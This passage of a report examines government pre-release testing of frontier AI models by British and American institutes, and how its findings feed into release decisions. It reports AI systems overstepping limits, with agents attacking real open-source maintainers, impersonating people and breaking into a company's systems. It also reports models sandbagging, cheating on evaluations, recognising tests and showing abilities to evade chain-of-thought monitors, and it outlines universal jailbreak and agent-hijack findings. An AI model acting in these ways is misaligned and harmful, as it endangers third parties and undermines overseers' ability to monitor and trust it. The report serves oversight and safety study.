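# Government review of AI models before release, and whether its interventions become predictable

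## What government review bodies are and what they may do

In pre-deployment review, a government body tests an AI model before the developer releases it for general use. The review applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, and covers both what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Developers use safeguards to try to keep a model from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor users, and limit who gets access. The two best-known review bodies are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and a centre in the US Commerce Department that has had three names since its founding. The US centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) from June 2025 to autumn 2026.

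Both governments set up these bodies to test AI models and gave neither a licensing role. But the US government blocked Mythos, an Anthropic model capable of carrying out cyberattacks, before allowing companies and agencies to have it in June 2026. A developer with a launch date, or a hospital that plans to build on a new model, now has reason to ask what a government may do with a test result and whether anyone could predict it.

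### Why governments began testing models themselves

On 26 October 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the UK institute and gave two reasons for it (*Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). First, he said that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework", because they did not always understand what their models could become capable of and had an incentive to build the best models fastest. Second, he said that only governments can properly assess risks to national security.

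A company can measure how well its model answers questions from a chemistry textbook, but only someone who knows the steps that weapons programmes keep secret can judge whether an answer supplies one. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding paper, makes the general point that tests touching on national security require very sensitive knowledge, so only governments can run them.

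The paper objected that company tests followed no common standard of quality or consistency, that most took place inside the leading firms, and that nobody outside could verify the results. This is a good argument for outside testers but a weaker one for government testers, since a competent private auditor with full access would solve most of these problems. The need for secret knowledge is the only argument specifically for using the state.

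Sunak also had a political motive, which he stated openly. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for a technology that nobody yet fully understood, and said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". According to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*, he acknowledged a week later, at the close of the AI summit at Bletchley Park, that binding requirements would probably be needed at some point, but he wanted to move quickly without them. The plan was to test first and legislate once the testers had learned something, which largely explains why the review bodies have such modest powers.

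### The UK institute since 2023

The UK body began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. In November the government made it permanent and renamed it the AI Safety Institute. Its access to models depended on promises from companies. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic committed before the Bletchley summit to let it examine their latest models ahead of release. By February 2024 the AI Safety Institute was reporting that pre-deployment testing had begun.

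The founding paper set out four things to test. One was whether a system could help people who want to do harm, for example in cybercrime, biology or chemistry. Another was damage to society through manipulation, bias or psychological effects. The institute was also to test safeguards and look for abilities that might let a system escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself to other machines. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on its *Fourth progress report* (2024).

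### The US centre and its three names

The United States placed its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement science, following President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the institute's first agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI would each give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would jointly research how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies, in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described as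 not legally binding.

President Trump repealed Biden's order, but the institute remained. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as a "pro-innovation, pro-science" body. Lutnick complained that officials had for too long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The tone changed more than the institute's role did. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* noted that the primary role looked more or less the same, since CAISI would still evaluate models, sign voluntary agreements and serve as the industry's main contact in government.

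On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also disclosed that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the directives of the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identified these as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Developers frequently provide reduced-safeguard models, with refusals or filters weakened or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Evaluators from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national-security experts, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

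NIST also claimed in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that had not yet been released. The figure is the centre's own count, and the announcement does not list the models or separate tests done before release from those done after.

By 11 May the link to the announcement on the Commerce Department's website led to an error page, and the department did not immediately explain why, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. People familiar with the matter later said that White House officials had told CAISI to take the notice down while they completed an executive order on model testing, according to a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times, *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (2026). The same people said that administration officials had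 then asked CAISI to stop issuing public assessments while agencies put the order into effect.

CAISI took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in autumn 2026. The name probably came from a Trump directive telling federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", which Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The new name was already in use on 12 October, when CNA published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

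NIST gives its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* a narrower set of risks than the UK institute took on in 2023. According to NIST's page for the centre, it is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page doesn't mention harms to society or loss of control. NIST also gives the centre work that a neutral laboratory would not have, such as assessing rival countries' systems and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

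Other governments have built similar bodies. Canada and Australia each have an AI safety institute, and Australia's deepened its partnership with the UK's AI Security Institute in May 2026. According to NIST, an International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science publishes shared testing practices. The European Union, which has an AI Office, differs in having binding rules for advanced AI.

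### Testing, advising, imposing conditions, forbidding

A government body that deals with a new model might hold any of four powers:

- **To test** is to get hold of the model and run experiments on it.
- **To advise** is to tell the developer, or a minister, what the experiments found and what might put it right.
- **To impose conditions** is to make release depend on something, such as a stronger filter or a shorter list of customers.
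- **To forbid** is to stop the release, for a time or for good.

In older industries, one agency often holds several of these powers, so they are easy to confuse. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* makes the comparison with cars. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars with dummies inside and publishes the results. It also sets national safety standards, and its research feeds into rules that manufacturers must follow. Neither of the two AI bodies can set binding rules.

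The British position is the clearer of the two because the government wrote it down at the start. In the founding paper for UK AISI, the government said that the institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. It said that evaluations are not pass/fail tests and set no conditions for deployment. Nor would the institute designate any system as "safe", since its tests might miss the limits of a model's abilities or fail to show that the safeguards work. UK AISI can therefore test what developers agree to hand over, and it can advise. The government hoped from the beginning that companies would act on the institute's findings, but gave it no means of making them do so. More recently, the AI Security Institute has described its role similarly, as support for companies' "safety-related decisions".

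CAISI also tests and advises. NIST lists voluntary agreements and voluntary standards among the centre's tasks, and none of the listed tasks would let it stop a release or attach conditions to one. In the May 2026 announcement, the agency described the purpose of the agreements as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements".

Even CAISSI's power to test is limited. It needs a company's cooperation to test a model that sits on the company's own servers. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so the centre can test one without the developer's agreement. Under its earlier name, it evaluated two from China, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. But it can download such models only after their developers release them, so it still needs cooperation to test any model before release.

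The US government can still stop a release. When companies and agencies regained access to Mythos in June 2026, Lutnick made the decision, announcing that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). CAISI did not make that decision, but it was a unit of Lutnick's department. When its testers raise a worry with a developer, they work for an official who can act on it, so their advice carries more weight than the word "voluntary" conveys. The Wall Street Journal's story describes the same pressure under the new Executive Order 14409. Analysts thought that companies might change their release plans if they feared that national-security officials would judge a model risky and slow it down.

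CAISI's powers are separate from the government's, so a developer has to check both to know what it may release. The voluntary agreements do not leave American developers free to release whatever they like, nor is the Mythos block evidence that CAISI licenses models.

### What it would mean for interventions to be predictable

An intervention, in this context, is any government act that delays, narrows, conditions or withdraws access to a model, whether by formal order or by request. Interventions are predictable to the extent that a developer or a user can answer four questions in advance:

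1. What triggers one? It might be a test score, a newly discovered way around the safeguards, or an official's alarm at a news story.
2. When does it come: before the launch, on the day, or months later when customers depend on the model?
3. What does it demand? Fixing a filter is a small matter next to cutting off every foreign customer.
4. What ends it? A repair might be enough, or a second test, or it might take a minister's signature.

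A government's interventions can be predictable in some respects and not in others. It could publish a precise trigger for intervening, for example, without making clear what it will demand, when it will act, or how long the intervention will last. The importance of each depends on who is affected. A company that has built a product on somebody else's model can tolerate strict demands made before launch, but a withdrawal afterwards may ruin it. The model's developer can plan around a delay with a known end, but an open-ended intervention puts the whole release in doubt.

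There are two ways to find the answers. One is to read the rules, which works from the first case if they are public and specific enough to exclude some outcomes. The other is to study what officials did before. Past practice can reveal even a secret rule, but this method requires several similar cases, reliable facts about each, and consistent decision-makers, and it fails without warning when their habits change.

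In the United States, outsiders can currently learn little from reading the rules. Executive Order 14409 uses a classified threshold of cyber capability to decide which models it covers. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give the Protect Democracy Project key documents on the voluntary testing framework. The nonprofit had sued for them under freedom-of-information law and had reached an agreement with the government in September. Companies in the framework may well know more than the public, which has to rely mostly on the small amount of past practice so far.

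Secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because a transparent review can still be unpredictable. Transparency is how much of the rules, results and reasons officials disclose, and to whom. A minister could publish every test report and explain every decision at length, yet decide each case by whether the safeguards are "appropriate", with no deadline. Anyone could then look up why the last model waited three weeks and still not know whether the next one would wait, or for how long. Lutnick's statement on Mythos also used the word "appropriate", and publishing the whole file behind it would not by itself turn that word into a standard the next developer could apply.

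UK AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results, as techUK (2024), a trade association, explained. Developers still know before handing over a model that the institute will report bad results but leave the release decision to them. Its response is predictable because it has no power to block a release. A body that could forbid releases would have to do more to make its decisions predictable. It could perhaps keep its test questions secret but announce what the tests cover, when they take place, what result is needed to pass and when a model may be retested, much as school examiners do.

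## How a model and its safeguards are tested, and what the tests have found

UK AISI and the US centre both depend on developers' cooperation, so a review starts with an agreement on access. The developer then delivers an early version of the model, often with a second model that has reduced safeguards. Testers measure what the model can do, and expert attackers try to get past its safeguards. The attackers report the flaws they find, the developer repairs them, and the attackers try again. In practice the steps overlap. UK AISI spent May to August 2025 attacking safeguards that OpenAI was still rebuilding, and OpenAI launched two products during that time.

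### What the developer hands over

A developer can refuse testers access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) relays a Financial Times story in which unnamed sources said Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the previous version, Mythos 5, and neither side said the relationship was over. UK AISI might still examine the new model later, but customers would already be using it with whatever safeguards it had at launch.

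A cooperating developer may give government testers much more access than any customer gets. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI received prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of the models with some guardrails removed, and the company's internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check conversations for danger, and OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts during the tests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both governments' testers, who received models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected and the scores that Anthropic's filters gave each attempt.

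Inside access helps testers find flaws faster, but it makes it harder to judge how easily an ordinary attacker could exploit them, because such an attacker can't see a filter's scores and risks a ban for triggering too many alerts. OpenAI pointed out that some of the failures UK AISI found would be much harder for a malicious user to reach. This is a fair point, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in making it.

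Anthropic has since made a broader promise to the US government. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) commits the company to giving designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff would work alongside the evaluators. UK AISI could not have relied on this promise for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic made it to the US government.

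### Why capability and safeguards need separate tests

When a model declines to answer a question about growing a virus, a tester can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test whose result depended on how refusals were counted. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September 2026, with 60 multiple-choice questions on the hands-on knowledge that someone would need to create a biological threat. It set the warning line at 80%, the consensus score of human experts. Astra scored 63% if refusals counted as wrong answers and 90% if they counted as right ones. OpenAI used the higher figure as a cautious upper bound.

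Testing a model with reduced safeguards removes most of this doubt, because the model usually answers. But the public can't use that version, so its score doesn't measure what an ordinary user could extract. Testers have to measure that by attacking the model with all its safeguards in place. A developer needs both results, because a weak filter matters little if the model contains no dangerous knowledge.

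In both kinds of test, a success by the model or the attacker is stronger evidence than a failure, so a review's alarming results are more reliable than its reassuring ones. If a model completes a cyberattack, it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it might have succeeded with better prompting, different tools or more computing time, which is why OpenAI calls its own capability results a lower bound. Similarly, a working jailbreak proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed attack may only mean that the attacker wasn't skilled enough.

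### UK AISI's simulated network attack

Most published government figures on the strongest American models are about cyberattacks and come from UK AISI. In 2026, US officials asked CAISI to stop issuing public assessments.

UK AISI's simpler cyber tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

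Each of those tasks tests one skill, while a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish. Each model can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) per attempt. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

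Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, reported that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, although Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had earlier reported 2.

Ten attempts are too few for fine comparisons. If two models each finished 45% of the time, their scores out of ten would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of comparisons. The rise from 3 to 6 is therefore weak evidence of improvement by itself. The later Mythos Preview also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts, which is better evidence that it was stronger. Neither the earlier version nor any other model had finished Cooling Tower before.

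The test set-up limits how much these results show about real attacks. UK AISI told the models to attack and gave them initial access to the network. The simulation had no human defenders, lacked much of the defensive software that companies use, and did not penalise a model for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

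By September there was some evidence on stronger targets, though not from a government. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that its experts had set the model to work, without technical guidance, on a widely used browser and an operating system, both with hardened defences. Astra produced working attacks on both. Irregular, a security company that also tested Astra before release, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two accounts may use "hardened" differently, and neither test involved a live security team defending a company's network.

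Models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure. UK AISI estimates how long a cyber task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. To keep results comparable over time, the institute limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task, so the results understate what they can do. Even with this limit, Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. A reviewer can infer from a perfect score that the model is at least this capable, but can't tell how much more it could do or rank it against the next model. UK AISI is now building simulations with active defenders.

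AISI also measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 it reported that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance of closed models released 4 to 7 months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. The gap roughly indicates how long a newly discovered capability stays with the few companies that have agreements with the reviewers.

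The British and American institutes published their first joint pre-deployment tests in late 2024, on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Those results are now only of historical interest, because the best models of 2024 could barely manage beginner-level cyber tasks.

### Biology and chemistry

Reviewers also test whether models can provide biological and chemical help. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that CAISI had been evaluating its models in both areas for more than a year. But the detailed biology scores in Astra's system card come from OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit, rather than from either government.

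One of these tests has 322 questions on what went wrong in a virology experiment. Each question offers several statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true one and no false ones. SecureBio gave the test to 36 virologists, who averaged 22%. Astra scored 56% when OpenAI ran the test. But picking the right statements from a list is quite different from growing a virus. OpenAI assumes that the main obstacle for a novice is practical laboratory skill, and it accepts that studies of people doing real laboratory work could change its assessment. A cyber test can come much closer to the harm itself, because the model has to carry out an attack on a simulated network, and testers can see whether it works.

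### UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 UK AISI's findings on Astra were mostly about how the model behaves and whether anyone could catch it misbehaving. Developers detect some misconduct by having another AI read a model's chain of thought, the working that it writes out before answering. UK AISI tested how far they could rely on this, and OpenAI printed the results in the system card:

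- Without writing any working, Astra could solve, about half the time, competition maths problems of a length that the institute put at 30.9 minutes. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.6 minutes. The more a model can do without written working, the less a monitor has to read.
- When told to obey some constraint on how it wrote its reasoning, Astra did so in 93% of samples, against 48% for Sol. Its control weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.
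- Its reasoning was more compressed than its predecessor's, though people could generally still follow it.
- On long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries that outside users are supposed to receive were missing.

The institute concluded that Astra has abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors, and did not claim that it does.

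On 28 September AISI added that Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people build into their own products. The targets were simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an account by the security company Socket. Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the finding is different from a test of whether a model can attack when told to.

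OpenAI's own tests were more reassuring. The company replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks with each model. Socket noted that Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. Both findings may well be right, since a model can be more careful than its predecessor in office coding and more reckless when trying to win a hacking exercise. The developer's results alone would have given readers too simple a view of Astra, which is a good practical argument for having a second tester.

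### Attacking the safeguards

Experts test safeguards by posing as malicious users and trying to get forbidden help, a practice known as red-teaming. The safeguards they attack consist largely of classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic deliberately sets its cyber classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls this zone a safety margin.

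Anthropic's scheme uses the margin to grade how serious a jailbreak is. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin, or ambiguous ones slightly past it. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them, and is the kind government testers mainly look for. A claim that someone "jailbroke" a model, without further detail, could refer to any of the three.

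The fullest public accounts of this work date from September 2025. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, and attacked it after release. It found two new security flaws. In certain circumstances, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's team at first thought other protections made the flaws impossible to exploit. The team then combined conventional software weaknesses with one specific to AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time.

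UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Both institutes attacked several versions of the classifiers protecting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. They found universal jailbreaks there too, most of which disguised harmful content so that the classifiers did not recognise it.

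### Report, repair and retest

OpenAI repaired the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of CAISI's report. OpenAI gave no other precise repair time, and Anthropic gave none at all. Not every flaw should be expected to be fixed that quickly. An engineer can find and fix the faulty code behind a software bug, but a jailbreak may exploit a general weakness in how a classifier processes text, in which case blocking one attack leaves similar ones working. One of the universal jailbreaks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them.

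UK AISI and OpenAI worked in rounds, meeting about once a week. The testers probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers probed it again. OpenAI responded to some reports with engineering fixes and to others by changing how it enforced its policies or training the classifiers further. By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. The testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but these now required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

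The companies wrote these accounts, and each had reason to show flaws it had already fixed. The governments endorsed the accounts, but only briefly. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers to concrete security improvements, and AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the testers had deep access. Both direct readers to the companies' posts for details. It is reasonable to believe the repairs happened, but the posts don't show what share of reported flaws the companies repaired or how long the slowest repair took.

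If an earlier attack no longer works in a retest, the developer has fixed that vulnerability, but the testers learn little about others. In February 2026, several months after the 2025 repairs, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

### How long a test has to last

Suppose that a safeguard has one particular flaw, and that a tester has a 2% chance of finding it on any given day. The chance of missing it that day is 98%. If each day is independent of the others, the chance of missing it for *n* days in a row is 0.98 to the power *n*:

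- over 5 days, 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90, a 90% chance of missing the flaw;
- over 30 days, 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55, a 55% chance of missing it.

The tester would need 35 days for a better-than-even chance of finding the flaw, and 149 days for a chance above 95%.

A clean result should therefore change a reviewer's mind only a little. If she initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the flaw exists, she should still think the chance is about 47% after five days without finding it, and about 35% after thirty days.

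Now suppose there are ten such flaws. Over thirty days the tester is almost certain (99.8%) to find at least one, but has well under a 1% chance of finding all ten. So a review that finds several flaws and gets them all repaired is a success, but it is also the result to expect when other flaws remain.

Better access can substitute for time. If access to the classifier's scores and design documents raises the tester's daily chance of finding the flaw from 2% to 10%, the chance of missing it in five days is 59%, about the same as in twenty-five days without that access. But the public arrives in large numbers at launch. If a thousand outsiders were each only a hundredth as likely as the tester to find the flaw on a given day, at least one of them would almost certainly find it within a month.

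In real testing, testers' chances improve as they learn, but colleagues who think alike will miss the same things. A company can also ban outsiders before they make progress, as OpenAI expected to. The 2% is invented for the example, and nobody knows the true rate for any model. Still, the arithmetic shows why a review of a few days can't establish that a safeguard is sound.

UK AISI had limited time for its monitoring tests of Astra, a frontier model, and could not complete the ones in which the model acts as an agent and uses tools to carry out long tasks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. In June 2026 it reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for its Fable 5 model, and that expert attackers were still looking. CAISI had also tested that model's safeguards.

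### Versions, test recognition and realism

Even with more time, reviewers may not test the version of a model that people end up using, because developers keep training it during the review and may continue afterwards. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI warned that later versions of the same model can change the institute's estimates without any new release. A larger computing budget can also change them, since Mythos Preview's performance was still improving when it reached the institute's limit of 100 million tokens. A review is best read as describing one version, with one set of safeguards and one budget.

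A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it placed an AI agent in a sealed environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed part of the institute's research history. A model that can work out who is testing it could, in principle, behave better for the tester than for customers.

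A model could also hide its abilities by deliberately underperforming in a test, which is called sandbagging. OpenAI checked whether Astra could do this undetected. When told to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, Astra lowered its score from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately answered wrong, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment is not evidence that Astra sandbags without being told to, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch a model that did so covertly.

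Other errors make a model look better than it is. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model might also have seen the answers during training. Astra got a perfect score on one public test of exploiting known software flaws, but OpenAI suspects that this overstates its ability. In one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different, already published one that it recalled. Reviewers can catch some of this by reading the full record of what a model did, but a short review may not leave enough time for that.

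Making tests more realistic can also make them riskier. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute deliberately tests models under permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off, to see what they can do. In one cyber exercise in 2026, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. Ticong reports 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project and posed as invented people to win a maintainer's approval. A person rejected the code, and investigators found that the episode caused no real-world harm.

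OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, gave more detail on the set-up. The instructions named the simulated networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of bounds. UK AISI had left the internet connected so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. Anthropic later paused some external cyber evaluations. On 1 October, UK AISI published an update on the changes it had made to secure its tests and the work still to do.

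## How test results enter the decision to release a model

Reviewers send their results to the developer, which decides whether to release the model. The developer weighs these results alongside its own under a safety policy that it wrote. At launch, it publishes a system card describing the tests, the safeguards and as much of its reasoning as it chooses to share.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, requires the company to judge how dangerous a model's capabilities are and whether the safeguards reduce the danger enough. A government finding could affect either judgement. If UK AISI showed that a model with reduced safeguards could break into well-defended networks, OpenAI might have to move the model to a higher risk category. If CAISI found a universal jailbreak, OpenAI might have to accept that the safeguards weren't ready. But OpenAI makes both judgements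 itself, as it did with GPT-6 Astra in August and September 2026.

### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra

On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from internal tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber capability in Astra. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than "High". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, gives two ways for a model to reach the Critical level:

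- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, at every level of severity and without human help.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, from start to finish, when someone gives it only a broad goal.

While still uncertain, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and set up monitoring for all uses of the model as an agent. It promised to have government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's own framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

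A break-in by its own agents was also slowing OpenAI down at the time. In July, agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but in response OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It kept a large training run for future versions on hold until 28 August.

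On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. Because Astra might have seen the answers to the public test of known software flaws, OpenAI had built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. While attacking these flaws, Astra found and used two more that V8's maintainers didn't know about. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, the browser attack escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a single HTML file.

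In the same post, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. As evidence on misuse, it reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. To test whether the models would act beyond their authority, OpenAI gave both very hard hacking tasks and left a tempting target in the surrounding security systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol went for the target in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

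These are large improvements, but about one in twelve of the jailbreak requests still got past Astra's refusals, so OpenAI also relies on classifiers and monitoring. The post doesn't give a refusal rate below which OpenAI would have held the model back, so outsiders can't check whether the safeguards improved enough to satisfy the policy.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but held back some functions. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give other defenders access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk got a version that refused a wider range of cyber requests. A monitor checked for unauthorised actions whenever the model used tools. If it paused a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user might have to review the action before continuing.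 Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported that the task would stop in software connected directly to the model.

OpenAI warned that these checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. So a business could have access to Astra on launch day and still be unable to run a particular job.

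### What outside testers contributed

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found signs that Astra recognised it was under evaluation in 41.1% of samples when it reasoned at length, according to the news site Forkast. If Astra suspected that the tempting target was part of a test, its perfect record there is weaker evidence of how it would behave at work. OpenAI partly conceded this on 9 September, six days after launch, when it added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. It also told readers to consider its results alongside the findings on test recognition.

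UK AISI had concluded that some of Astra's abilities could help it evade monitoring, and OpenAI accepted in the card's summary that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. OpenAI still released the model, pointing out that testers had mostly told Astra to evade the monitors and that in other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol did.

OpenAI attributed the extra monitoring at launch to its own experience of using Astra internally, which it said had shaped the safeguards for customers. UK AISI may also have influenced those safeguards. The system card shows that OpenAI received and published the institute's findings, but this is weaker evidence of influence than an account of what OpenAI changed because of them.

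The influence of UK AISI's other main finding, on unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, is even harder to trace because the institute published it on 28 September, 25 days after the launch. The public record does not establish whether OpenAI knew about the finding when it decided to release the model.

Even less is public about the American testers. OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies, but its post of 1 September mentions no government test or result. Officials had asked CAISI to stop issuing public assessments, so the published documents would look the same whether its testers had privately raised a serious objection to Astra or none at all.

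Nothing public shows that a government finding delayed Astra, changed its risk category or removed one of its functions. OpenAI's own policy is enough to explain the delay, because it required stronger safeguards for a model that might be Critical. The best public evidence that government testing changes anything is still the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made to their safeguards in 2025 in response to findings. Those repairs show that findings improved products, but not that they determined whether or when a company released them.

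### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, two months before OpenAI raised the alarm about Astra. Most of the order concerns defending government networks and critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Section 3 contains the rules for new models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to build a review process. They had to consult the commerce secretary, through the head of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI, the NIST centre that already had testing agreements with developers.

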